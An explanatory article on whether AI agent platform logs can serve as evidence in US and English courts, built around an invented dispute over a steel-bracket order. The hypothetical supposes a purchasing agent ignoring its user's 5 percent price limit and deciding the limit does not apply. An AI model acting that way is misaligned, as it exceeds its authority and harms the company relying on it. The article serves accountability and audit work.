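# Whether Logs from Hosted AI Agent Platforms Can Serve as Legal Evidence

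## What an agent platform records and what a court asks of a record

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, often over many steps. Many companies rent agents on a hosted agent platform, a service whose vendor runs the agents on its own machines or a cloud provider's, and connect them to their email, databases and purchasing accounts. When something goes wrong, the vendor usually has the fullest account of what the agent did. Whether a court or regulator can rely on that account depends partly on what the software stored and who could have changed it since, and partly on the law of evidence.

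### A disputed order

The invented case below extends an example from *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), a news analysis of new US guidance for prosecutors.

A manufacturer buys steel brackets under a yearly contract at $10.00 each. One evening, its purchasing manager types an instruction into the company's purchasing application to renew the contract at the supplier's current list price, provided the rise is no more than 5 percent, and to order the January stock. The application passes the task to a hosted agent. Shortly after 2 a.m., with nobody at work, the agent reads the supplier's price list, changes the price in the buyer's contract database to $11.40, emails the supplier to accept that price, and orders 5,000 brackets for $57,000. The buyer refuses to pay because the manager had allowed at most $10.50 per bracket. The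 supplier replies that the order came from the buyer's own account and that it has an email accepting the price.

Several explanations fit these facts. The agent may have ignored the limit, or the manager may have forgotten to type it. A colleague on the night shift may have approved the higher price when the agent paused to ask. Somebody else may have used the agent's credentials. The differences matter legally because, under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract formed with the help of an electronic agent is not invalid for that reason alone, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the party the contract would bind. The dispute will probably depend on what the buyer authorised and what the agent then did, and the evidence for both is spread across six systems.

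### Who holds which record

| System | What it records of the night | Who holds the record | Who could alter or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's application | The manager's instruction, her user name, the time | The buyer | The buyer's administrators |
| Identity system, which checks who signs in and what they may do | Which account obtained access, when, with what permissions | The buyer or its identity vendor | Administrators at either |
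| Agent runtime, the software that passes text to the model and handles its tool calls | Each step of the run | The platform vendor | The vendor; often the buyer, by deletion |
| Model provider | Text sent to the model and text it returned, if stored | The provider, often the same company as the vendor | The provider |
| Email service | The message and its delivery | The buyer's email vendor, with a second copy at the supplier's | Each side, for its own copy |
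| Ordering service | Order number, account, quantity, price | The supplier | The supplier |

The first two records are created before the agent acts. They bear on authority, but they have a weakness as proof for the buyer because the buyer's own staff control them. The identity log has a further weakness, because it cannot separate the manager's actions from the agent's if the agent works under her account instead of its own.

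More of the run passes through the agent runtime than through any other system. A tool call is a request that the agent makes to outside software. The four that matter here are reading the price list, changing the contract, sending the email and placing the order. A trace is the linked record of all the steps in a run. OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for agents that OpenAI hosts, uses "trace" more narrowly, for the record of one turn, which is a single cycle of work within a longer session. It calls each recorded step a span. Traces get long quickly. In OpenAI's worked example, a 97-second turn produced 24 spans, of which three were for agents (the main agent and two helpers), eleven for model responses and ten for tool calls.

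The vendor stores the trace, but the customer may also control it. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, a customer of Anthropic's hosted agents can archive a session, which preserves its history, or delete it, which permanently removes the record, its events and the files the session produced. Customers can also change an agent's tools during a session without changing the agent's stored definition, so that definition does not prove which tools the agent had at a given moment. The retention periods that enterprise customers set for their chats do not apply to Anthropic's hosted agents.

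The model provider may not have a copy. Under zero data retention, Robinson explains, the provider keeps neither the prompts nor the model's answers after processing them, though each provider makes its own exceptions. The platform's record may also name the wrong provider. Many platforms format their records according to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for operating data, whose *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* warn that the field naming the provider reflects best knowledge and may differ from the company that ran the model.

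The email and ordering records are the best check on the trace because other companies' systems created them. The supplier's order record comes from a party with $57,000 at stake, but if the same price appears in the supplier's system, the delivered email and the vendor's trace, it is hard to argue that one side made it up.

Records don't have to be divided this way. Customers who run agents themselves with Anthropic's software kit can send the operating data to any compatible store, including one on their own machines. The customer then holds the main record, and the supplier's lawyer will ask what the customer did with it.

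### Inside a log entry

An entry for the last of the four tool calls might look like this:

```
trace:      run-0417
step:       09
operation:  execute_tool
tool:       place_order
call id:    call_7Q2
caller:     purchasing-agent
start:      2026-11-13 02:16:41 UTC
duration:   640 ms
status:     completed
arguments:  item M8-bracket, quantity 5000, unit price 11.40
result:     order PO-55812, accepted
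```

Everything down to the status line is tool-call metadata, which describes the call but excludes the data that the agent sent or the service returned. The last two lines are that data, and many logs lack them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name but makes arguments and results opt-in, and warns that both may contain sensitive information. In OpenAI's hosted agents, by contrast, tracing is on by default for new sessions, and a tool span contains the arguments and, when available, the result.

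Without its last two lines, the mock entry would still prove that the agent called the ordering tool at 02:16, but not how many brackets it ordered or at what price, which is the whole dispute. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls such an action covered but not recoverable, because the record includes the event but omits the fields needed to reconstruct it. The paper also points out that responsibility in these systems tends to run along a chain, from user to agent to add-on skill to tool to outside service, and that a log often preserves only the link that executed the call. The mock entry, for example, lists "purchasing-agent" as the caller and does not include the manager's name.

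A full entry also has limits. "Accepted" is the reply that the runtime received from the ordering service. It does not show whether the supplier's system booked the order, but an investigator can use the order number to check there. Approvals need their own entry. Anthropic provides an event that marks a pending tool call as allowed or denied and includes the call's identifier, so if the night-shift colleague did click "allow", the session's events should contain the click.

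The reasoning trace is the text that a model generates while working towards an answer or an action. In the example, it might show the agent noticing the 5 percent limit and deciding that it does not apply. Customers do not always get this text in a form they can keep. Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* describes a console that displays the model's thinking beside the tool calls with their inputs and results. Only a customer's developers and administrators can open the console. In the programming interface, however, Anthropic defines the thinking event as "a progress signal, not a content carrier," and the event has an identifier and a time but no text. An engineer at the buyer might read the agent's reasoning on a screen but not find it in the events that a program collected.

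Courts will usually receive an export, a copy of log records that the customer downloads from the platform. Anthropic's console offers session events as a file, and Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a single file that covers an agent's turns, messages, model calls and actions. An export can be incomplete even if no one has tampered with it. OpenAI builds traces only after a turn ends, delivers them in pages that the customer must request one after another, and includes only those available at the time of the request. Its *Observability and usage* guide says that the interface does not report whether a command's output was cut short. An export with a missing page or shortened output may therefore look exactly like the record of a short run.

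### The questions a court asks

Evidence law varies between countries and between US states, but the questions US federal courts ask are fairly typical. The easiest requirement to meet is relevance. An item is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. The order entry is clearly relevant, but traces of the same agent booking hotel rooms in October probably are not, unless the buyer wants to show that the agent habitually ignored spending limits.

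To authenticate an item, the party offering it must produce enough proof for a factfinder to conclude that it is what the party claims. If the buyer offers a file as "the platform's record of our agent's run on November 13", somebody has to connect the file to the platform and the run. The buyer's engineer can testify about how she downloaded it, but she probably knows much less about how the vendor's runtime produced it and nothing about who at the vendor had access to it before she downloaded it. Authentication doesn't establish that the contents are true, so an authenticated log may still contain an error, such as a wrong price.

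Hearsay causes more confusion, because a trace mixes several kinds of material. Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside the courtroom, offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts distrust it because nobody can cross-examine the speaker, although they accept many exceptions, including one for records that a business keeps routinely. US courts have mostly held that a time stamp generated by software is not hearsay, since no person asserted anything. The manager's instruction is a command, not an assertion, and the buyer offers it to show that the manager gave it. The agent's email accepting $11.40 matters as an act with legal effect, much like a signature. A sentence that the model wrote in its reasoning or in a summary, such as "the supplier confirmed that this price includes freight", is harder to classify. It reads like testimony, but no person wrote it, and it may repeat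 something that a person at the supplier did write.

Under the rule on originals, a party who wants to prove what a document contains must ordinarily produce the original or an acceptable duplicate, and may not describe it from memory instead. For electronic data, a printout or other readable output counts as an original if it accurately reflects the data. An export can therefore qualify, but missing pages or clipped results can put its accuracy in dispute.

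All these rules concern admissibility, which is whether the court will consider the item at all. Weight is how far the judge or jury then believes it. Admitted evidence often carries little weight. For example, a judge may well admit the buyer's export even though the supplier objects that the buyer could have deleted the sessions that hurt its case, and the jury may then find the objection convincing and disregard the export.

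### How a regulator's review differs

A trial tests specific items of evidence that opposing parties present to a judge or jury. A regulator or prosecutor reviewing a company works less formally and often much earlier, requesting documents, interviewing staff and assessing how the company controls its AI agents. The rules on hearsay and originals do not apply to such a review. Even in formal hearings, US federal agencies may accept any kind of documentary evidence, though they are supposed to exclude irrelevant or repetitive material.

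Suppose the bracket supplier turns out to be under sanctions and the order leads to a federal investigation. In December 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Robinson reports that the underlying memo directs prosecutors to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the human instructions and decisions around its AI and of what the system did. One of the memo's example questions is whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across systems and third parties. Even with a trace that any judge would admit, the buyer could fail to meet that standard if nobody at the company can connect the trace to the email and the order.

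Gaps in a record also count differently at trial and in a compliance review. At trial, a missing argument field means that one side lacks proof on a point, and the court will not usually punish that side unless it lost data that it had a duty to keep. In a compliance review, the reviewer can ask why the company chose to record so little. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure, and that prosecutors may give credit to a program that took the risks seriously even if it failed to prevent misconduct.

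### Where opinions divide

Lawyers and engineers take three broad views of such logs. Some think ordinary evidence rules already admit them, and that doubts about a particular log affect how much weight it gets. Others think a party should first have to show that the computer system produces reliable output. The most demanding view is that a log should be trusted only if it is tamper-evident (later changes to it can be detected) and has been witnessed by someone independent of its keeper.

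These views part on four points:

- They disagree about which actions and details a record must contain before it proves what an agent did.
- They disagree about whether tool-call metadata suffices or a factfinder also needs the model's reasoning.
- They put different prices on a missing digital signature, the mark that lets an outsider check who issued a file and whether it has changed.
- They draw different consequences from the fact that the vendor, who may itself be at fault, holds the record.

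## The view that existing evidence rules already admit these logs

Courts have handled computer records for decades, mostly without special rules. In the Pennsylvania case *In re F.P.*, a defendant argued that instant messages were inherently unreliable because anyone with the right password could send one in another person's name. The court replied that people also forge signatures and steal letterhead, and saw "no justification for constructing unique rules of admissibility" for electronic messages. Lawyers who think agent logs need no new law similarly argue that a log is a computer record like any other, already admissible under the Federal Rules of Evidence, and that an opponent who doubts it can challenge it before the jury.

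The dispute over the steel brackets would probably go to a state court, since federal courts hear contract disputes between citizens of different states only when more than $75,000 is at stake. But most states have modelled their evidence rules on the federal ones, so the federal rules are a reasonable guide to what a state court would admit.

### The method in *Lorraine*

Lawyers usually start from *Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance*, a dispute over an arbitrator's power to decide the amount owed for lightning damage to a yacht. Both sides attached emails to their motions, but neither offered testimony about where the emails came from. Magistrate Judge Grimm (2007) rejected both motions and used the case to write a general guide to electronic evidence, which quotes *In re F.P.* at length.

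Grimm compares the rules to a series of hurdles, all of which a record must clear to be admitted. Four of them are relevance, authenticity, hearsay and the rule on originals. The fifth, which could matter for an agent's logs, is that the danger of unfair prejudice must not substantially outweigh the record's value as proof. If the model had written "the limit is only advisory" while working on the order, the buyer's lawyer might argue that jurors would mistake the sentence for the company's own attitude to its contracts.

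The judge decides whether a reasonable jury could find a record authentic, and the jury then decides whether it is. The evidence the jury hears on authenticity must itself be admissible. The judge alone decides whether an item is hearsay and may consider inadmissible material in doing so.

Grimm calls the first of these steps "not a particularly high barrier" and says that parties who fail it almost always do so through their own lack of preparation. His examples include *In re Vee Vinhnee*, in which a party could not authenticate its own electronic business records.

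### Authenticating the bracket trace

Under Rule 901(a) in U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the proof needed to authenticate an item depends on what the party claims the item is. The buyer therefore has less to prove if it claims less. It needs only the testimony of the engineer who downloaded the log to authenticate it as "the file I downloaded from the platform on November 20," but it needs much more to authenticate it as "a complete record of everything our agent did on November 13."

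Rule 901(b) lists ways to meet the standard, and a party may combine them or use others. Three of them suit an agent log.

The buyer could call a witness with knowledge under 901(b)(1). Grimm explains that the witness need not have seen the particular record being made, as long as she knows how the system routinely makes records of that kind. But she must give specifics about how the system creates, stores and preserves the data without alteration. The buyer's engineer can describe what the agent's traces normally look like and how she exported this one, but she would have little to say about how the vendor stores them.

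The buyer could also rely on the record's distinctive characteristics, under 901(b)(4). In *United States v. Siddiqui*, one of Grimm's examples, an appeals court accepted an email on circumstantial evidence alone: the defendant's work address, his nickname, and subjects that witnesses said he had discussed with them. The circumstantial evidence for the bracket trace is stronger. The trace contains an order number that the supplier's system issued, and a price and quantity that match the supplier's records. It would be odd for the supplier to rely on order PO-55812 while denying that the trace recording it is genuine.

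Rule 901(b)(9), the method written with machines in mind, accepts evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result." The drafters' notes, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), give X-rays as the familiar example and the computer as a more recent one. For an agent log, the process is the logging. The buyer would have to show that the runtime records the right tool, time and arguments when the agent calls a tool, but not that the agent makes sensible purchases. A log that correctly records a foolish order is still accurate, which is probably the best answer to the objection that a court can't trust an agent's log because it can't trust the agent.

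An expert could test the logging by having the agent place a few trial orders and comparing the log entries with what the ordering service received. It is uncertain how much of this a judge would want. A treatise that Grimm quotes suggests that data a computer only stores raise no special problem, while data it processes may need more explanation the more complex and novel the processing is. The order entry is close to stored data. A dashboard that labels the run "spending policy violated" has processed the data, and the buyer would have to explain how the label was produced.

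### A certificate in place of a witness

Calling engineers to court is expensive, especially when nobody seriously doubts the record. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), an article in the judges' journal *Judicature*, gives the example of Bradley Manning's court-martial in Maryland. The prosecution wanted to use an archived copy of a WikiLeaks page, and the judge would admit it only if the archive's custodian came from San Francisco to testify.

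Two rules now let a party offer a signed certificate instead of calling a witness to authenticate a record. Rule 902(11), the older one, covers business records, and the custodian or another person qualified to describe how the business keeps them signs the certificate. Rule 902(13), in force since December 2017, covers records "generated by an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result." This fills a gap because much machine output is not a business record. Joseph's *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* lists app-generated data and a security system's entry and exit records among the things Rule 902(13) covers.

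The closest published parallel to an agent log is a hypothetical case in the *Judicature* article. A hacker attacks a company's website, and the web server automatically logs every connection, including the address it came from and the page it requested. Before 902(13), the company needed an expert to give live testimony explaining the server, the search and the log. Under the rule, the expert can explain them in a signed certificate instead, and the company gives the other side written notice and a chance to inspect the certificate and the log. If the other side does not dispute the logging process in time, the expert does not have to testify. The buyer could follow the same steps for logs from an agent runtime, provided somebody at the vendor will sign the certificate.

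A certificate can establish that the log accurately records what the system did, but the *Judicature* article warns against using it to bring in the signer's interpretation. A vendor engineer who writes that the agent "disregarded the customer's limit" is giving an opinion and would have to testify. A certificate also doesn't show who used an account. In *United States v. Browne*, which the article discusses, prosecutors had Facebook's certified records of chats from an account in the name "Billy Button", but still had to show who had used it. They relied on the defendant's admission to the police, the victims' identification of him and a phone found at his home. To show that the purchasing manager gave the instruction, the buyer would similarly need its own sign-in records or, more simply, the manager's testimony.

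### What happened in 19 federal cases

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the online edition of the *Texas Law Review*, gives some idea of how these rules work in practice. It covers federal opinions from January 1, 2020 to April 1, 2026, found by searching Westlaw and Lexis, the main legal databases, for "901(b)(9)". Only 19 met the criteria.

| Finding | Opinions, out of 19 |
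|---|---|
| Civil cases | 12 |
| Criminal cases | 7 |
| Evidence admissible, or potentially so | 12 |
| Evidence excluded, or should have been | 7 |
| Party offering the evidence relied on 901(b)(9) | 2 |
| Opinion also mentioned a witness with knowledge | 13 |
| Opinion also mentioned a certificate under 902(11)–(14) | 5 |

Authentication therefore failed in at most seven of the 19 cases, or 37 percent. The true figure may be lower, because the essay does not separate exclusions for poor authentication from those on other grounds. The sample also overrepresents disputed logs. Judges rarely write opinions about exhibits nobody contests, so the many logs admitted without argument are missing.

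The view that ordinary rules suffice has stronger support in the 17 cases where the party offering the evidence did not rely on 901(b)(9), usually presenting a witness who knew the system instead. In ten of those cases, the evidence was still admissible or potentially admissible. In *United States v. Gafford*, an appeals court accepted testimony about tracking missing mail with an Apple AirTag from a witness who was "not familiar with the internal operations of the device." By that standard, the buyer's engineer knows more than enough to testify about the logs.

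Other judges have found the certificates inadequate. In *Magee v. Noe*, a Mississippi court refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. In *United States v. Gogic*, the only case of the 19 that involved AI, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages from an encrypted platform, allegedly decrypted and organised with AI. The New York judge declined to admit them across the board because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability" of the information. The reporter to the federal committee that drafts evidence rules has since noted that the court arguably erred by treating a question of reliability as one of authenticity.

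That criticism points to a weakness in the view, because if the buyer authenticates its trace through the engineer alone, nobody has to show that the runtime records events accurately. The essay therefore recommends keeping 901(b)(9) as a backstop for now, though it argues that the provision does not belong among the authentication rules. The committee's proposed Rule 707 would require proof of reliability for products of AI, but it could not take effect before December 2029.

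### Why a machine's record is usually not hearsay

In the leading case, Border Patrol agents arrested a man at night near the Mexican border in January 2003 for illegally re-entering the United States. He insisted that he had still been in Mexico. One of the agents had recorded the location with a handheld GPS device, and at trial the government showed a Google Earth image with a digital tack at her coordinates, clearly north of the border. Nobody testified about how the tack got there, and the defence objected that the image was hearsay.

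Judge Kozinski (2015), in *United States v. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado*, held that a Google Earth tack labelled with coordinates was not hearsay, because the federal rules define a statement as a *person's* assertion and the program had done "the real work". He accepted that the tack asserted that the place had those coordinates, and said it would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed and labelled it by hand, like an X on a paper map marked "hidden treasure". The court typed the coordinates into Google Earth itself, got an identical tack, and concluded that the program had placed the original. Kozinski cited decisions from five other federal appeals courts that had taken the same view of machine statements.

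In the ruling, Kozinski wrote that machine malfunction and tampering are matters for authentication, where the party offering the output would have to show that the program is reliable. He thought a programmer could do this, or "a witness who frequently works with and relies on the program." The second option would help a buyer whose vendor refuses to provide a witness.

Most of the mock log entry fits this doctrine easily. The rest of the trace fits it less consistently, as the table shows for a case in which the buyer offers the trace against the supplier.

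| Part of the trace | Source | Hearsay? |
|---|---|---|
| Time, duration and status of a call | Runtime software | No, because no person made a statement |
| Manager's instruction | A person | No, because it is a command |
| Item, quantity and price in the order | The model | No, because placing an order is an act with legal effect |
| Price list that the agent read | The supplier's staff | No, because the rules exempt an opposing party's own statements |
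| Colleague's comment on approving: "I checked, and this is still the cheapest supplier" | A person | Yes, if the buyer offers it to prove that the supplier was the cheapest |
| Model's note: "the supplier confirmed that this price includes freight" | The model, perhaps repeating a person | Disputed |

Whether the hearsay rule excludes a statement in a log can depend on which party offers it. If the supplier offers the colleague's comment against the buyer, the exemption for an opponent's statements covers it, because the colleague was the buyer's employee and was writing about her work.

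### Text that a language model wrote

The model's note about freight is the hardest item. Under a literal reading of the rules, nothing a language model writes can be hearsay, because only a person can make a statement and a language model is not a person. According to Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California courts*, California law leads to the same result because its rule also requires a human speaker. A federal court has called ChatGPT "a tool, not a person", but Crowell & Moring's *AI Privilege Case Tracker* shows that the phrase comes from a ruling on whether a litigant had to hand over her AI materials, not on hearsay.

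By contrast, internetcases (2025), a blog on internet law, argues that courts will look at where the content came from. If a model rewords factual claims that somebody gave it, the output may still be that person's statement. Otherwise any litigant could get around the hearsay rule by asking a chatbot to summarise the hearsay. If a salesperson at the supplier wrote in an email that the price included freight, and the agent condensed this into its note, the claim is still the salesperson's, and a lawyer would want to cross-examine the salesperson about it. Rule 805, on hearsay within hearsay, already requires each layer of a combined statement to qualify separately. A judge could apply it here by ignoring the model and asking whether the salesperson's email would be admissible.

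But the salesperson may never have written that, because language models sometimes invent facts. In that case the note doesn't repeat a human statement, so the hearsay rule doesn't exclude it, even though it is worthless as proof of the freight terms. The precedents don't help much with this. According to the notes to the *Judicature* article, two of the decisions on Kozinski's list concerned a phone company's billing data and the readings of laboratory instruments. Those machines measure or count, and an expert can check whether they do it correctly. Kozinski's court could type in the coordinates and get the same tack, but an agent given the same instruction twice may write two different notes.

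Some lawyers conclude that the categories of evidence need changing. A post on Pace University's advocacy blog suggests that AI output may have to become a new kind of evidence, because it reads like human speech but nobody can cross-examine its source. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) describes AI-generated text as content that "feels authored, although no human wrote it." Jurors may trust it as they would a witness.

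A litigant might also argue that the customer is the speaker, though this seems a weak argument for hearsay purposes. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, reports an appeals ruling that under the federal hacking law a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing". The litigant could reason that perhaps a person also makes the agent's assertions. But a written assertion counts as a statement only if it is a person's, and the purchasing manager was asleep at 2 a.m. and asserted nothing about freight.

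Courts can probably apply the ordinary rules despite this uncertainty, because the buyer rarely needs to prove that what the model wrote is true. The buyer can offer the note to show what text the agent had produced before placing the order, which involves no hearsay, and prove the freight terms with the supplier's email. A party whose only evidence of an outside fact is the model's output has a weak case under any set of rules.

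### Business records and missing entries

The human-written parts of a trace that count as hearsay need an exception, usually Rule 803(6), which covers business records. It applies when somebody with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the event. The business must have made and kept such records as a regular practice. A custodian can establish these conditions by testimony or certificate. The opponent can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

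The colleague's comment might qualify if the buyer requires staff to give reasons for approvals and keeps those reasons on record. Using the traces in the ordinary course of business, for example to reconcile orders each month, would also help the buyer. A company that first opened its traces when the supplier sued will find it harder to call them records of its regular activity.

*Browne* illustrates a further difficulty with the vendor's records. Prosecutors argued that the Facebook chats were entirely Facebook's business records. The appeals court agreed only in part. Facebook's records could confirm that certain accounts had communicated at certain times, but Facebook neither checked nor relied on what the users wrote. The vendor of an agent platform is in much the same position. It may bill by usage and so depend on accurate counts and times, but it has no business reason to check whether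 brackets cost $10.50 or $11.40. Its business-records certificate would then cover the metadata but not the contents, though a 902(13) certificate could still establish that the platform accurately stored the contents it received.

Under Rule 803(7), if a business regularly records events of a certain kind, the absence of an entry can help prove that the event did not happen. The buyer might use this rule to argue that nobody approved the higher price, because the platform logs every approval and the log for this run contains none. The buyer would have to show that it downloaded the whole log, since an approval could also be absent because a page was missing from the export.

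### Printouts and summaries

The rule on originals is the easiest to satisfy. Rule 1001(d) treats an accurate printout of electronic data as an original, so the buyer can print the trace instead of bringing the vendor's server to court. Rule 1003 admits duplicates on the same terms as originals unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the duplicate would be unfair.

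A long run can produce thousands of log entries, too many for a jury to read. Rule 1006 allows a party to present a chart or summary in place of records too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, provided the other side can inspect the underlying material. In the bracket case, the buyer might present a one-page timeline of the four tool calls and make the full export available to the supplier's lawyers. If a language model wrote the timeline, the buyer should expect questions about that model as well.

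### Chatbot histories and the first agent rulings

Courts have more experience with a related kind of record, people's chatbot conversations. A *Washington Post* review found such conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The real number is probably higher because much of the evidence that investigators and litigants collect never becomes public. In one case, a teenager known as R.K.C. sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health problems, and the defence obtained his ChatGPT history, including a message asking what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. In another, OpenAI reported a Florida user, Darren Zhou, who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, and the police used the conversations as evidence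 that his threats were credible. ABC 17 News reports that prosecutors have also used chatbot conversations in the Los Angeles wildfire arson case and a 2024 murder trial in Virginia.

These cases are weaker precedents than they seem because neither tested the chats at trial. R.K.C.'s lawyers settled with three of the companies and dropped the claim against the fourth, and Zhou pleaded guilty. Two federal rulings from February 2026 that lawyers often cite concerned privilege and work product, the protections that let a litigant withhold certain material, and did not decide whether a jury could see AI records. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) explains that a New York judge refused to protect a criminal defendant's AI documents, while a Michigan magistrate judge protected the ChatGPT queries of a plaintiff without a lawyer.

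Chat histories are also easier to admit than agent traces. The important part of a chat is usually what the user typed, and it is usually offered against the user. R.K.C.'s message was his own statement, offered by his opponents, so the hearsay rule would not have excluded it, although his father's remark within it would have needed separate analysis. The chatbot's replies hardly mattered. In the bracket case, the model and the runtime produced the important lines, and the buyer wants to use its own agent's record in its own favour, so the exemption for an opponent's statements does not help. A party offering a trace must also use it to prove that something happened in another company's system, while a party offering a chat only has to prove that somebody wrote the words recorded in it.

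No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI agent's action log is admissible, though a judge may have admitted one without writing an opinion. The closest decision is *Airbnb v. Tillman*, which a federal magistrate judge in Kansas issued on December 2, 2026. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes the dispute. A court order in the trademark case required written safeguards before either side submitted confidential files to an AI tool. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself, gave OpenAI's Codex agent access to a folder on his hard drive that contained Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, but the judge held that giving the agent access amounted to submitting the files. The judge barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay some of Airbnb's costs.

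The reported facts about what the agent did came from Tillman. He acknowledged at a deposition that AI had examined an expert's report, and in an email he described the Codex project and its access to the folder. Because these were an opposing party's statements, Airbnb could use them without authenticating any log entries. If he had denied that the agent opened the report, Airbnb would probably have needed the agent's session records, and the judge might have had to decide what was required to admit them.

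## The view that computer output must first be shown reliable

Under the ordinary rules, the buyer in the bracket dispute could get its trace admitted through an engineer who has never seen the platform's code, and the supplier would then have to find any fault in the logging. Some judges, defence lawyers and campaigners think this puts the burden on the wrong side. They argue that a party relying on a computer's record should first have to show that the computer works, because the other party often has no way to show a fault.

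A computer can fail in several ways. It may record an event wrongly, or record it correctly but later lose or alter the entry. It may also draw a wrong conclusion from correct entries, as when a fraud detector flags a legitimate payment.

### What American Express could not prove

Vee Vinhnee filed for bankruptcy in California in July 2003. American Express asked the court to rule that he still had to repay $41,597.63 of credit card debt. He did not come to the trial, but American Express still lost because the judge refused to admit its monthly statements as evidence. Klein (2005), writing for a panel of three bankruptcy judges, upheld the refusal in *In re Vee Vinhnee*.

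The company's records custodian had given the usual testimony for business records, but the judge also wanted to hear about the computer. The custodian could not name the model or say what kind of software it ran, but assured the judge that "there's no way that the computer changes numbers." The judge let the company file a written declaration after the trial. The man who signed it named the mainframes and the software and said they were reliable, but he did not give his job title or training. Klein remarked that the trial court could not tell whether he was an experienced manager of computer records "or a janitor." The company would have won most of its $19,868.76 claim if the statements had been admitted.

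Klein's main question was whether the record the company retrieved was the same as the one it had stored. He used an eleven-step test by the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried. Most of the steps are easy to meet, such as showing that the business uses a computer, keeps it in good repair and followed the proper procedure to print the data. The difficult step requires built-in safeguards that ensure accuracy and identify errors. Klein took this to include five kinds of control, which the table applies to the bracket trace.

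| What the court wanted American Express to describe | What the buyer would have to find out |
|---|---|
| Control of access to the database | Who can open or delete stored sessions |
| Control of access to the programs | Who can change the code that writes the log entries |
| Logging of changes to the data | Whether an edit or deletion leaves an entry of its own |
| Backup practices | Whether an older copy exists for comparison |
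| Audit procedures | Whether anyone regularly checks that stored entries are intact |

The buyer's engineer could probably answer for her own company's administrators, but only the vendor could answer the rest.

*Vinhnee* has limited authority. *New Rules for Electronic Records?* (Axelrod, 2006) reports that the panel rejected the prevailing standard for electronic records and that its decisions bind only bankruptcy courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. The panel also allowed judges to insist on this much proof without requiring them to. The standard can be met. Midpage's *American Express Bank FSB v. Diane Deering* (2016) summarises a Maine case in which American Express sued another cardholder who did not appear at trial. This time, an employee of 40 years explained how the company captured transactions, archived them and reproduced the statements, and the trial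 court admitted the records.

The test is less effective at detecting errors in the original recording. Klein wrote that the focus was on how a business preserves a record, not on how the record was created. A system that logged the wrong price and then preserved it unchanged would meet most of his requirements.

### Horizon and the English presumption

The best-known case of faulty recording is Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in its branches in the late 1990s. The technology company Fujitsu supplied and ran it. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the self-employed subpostmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions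 in the previous eleven years. In May 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the convictions in bulk.

English law made it easy to rely on Horizon. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer-produced document unless the party offering it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. The Post Office wanted the section repealed, according to the Law Gazette, and the Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the burden moves back to the party relying on the software, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). But subpostmasters needed evidence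 of a possible malfunction to challenge the presumption, and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil action by about 550 subpostmasters, that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts on many occasions. He found that the original version, which branches used until 2010, was "not remotely robust." He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that anyone could do this.

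Fujitsu also kept the audit data, a detailed archive of what happened at each branch counter. Subpostmasters could not consult it. The Post Office could request extracts, but its contract limited how many it could have without paying extra, and it often relied on less detailed reports. In 2013 one of its own analysts, Helen Rose, examined a payment that the system had reversed automatically, although the ordinary data seemed to show that a subpostmaster had reversed it. If the agent works under the manager's account, the buyer's identity log could similarly make the agent's actions look like the manager's.

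Horizon is an imperfect parallel for an agent platform because it calculated balances from transactions at thousands of branches, while an agent's runtime mostly records calls as it makes them, which leaves less room for error. The parallel is closer on custody, because an outside company could change Horizon's accounts and also held the best evidence of whether it had.

### Where reform of the presumption stands

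The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69 through an amendment to a criminal justice bill (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). By March she had replaced it with a milder version, which would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. In other cases, the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable.

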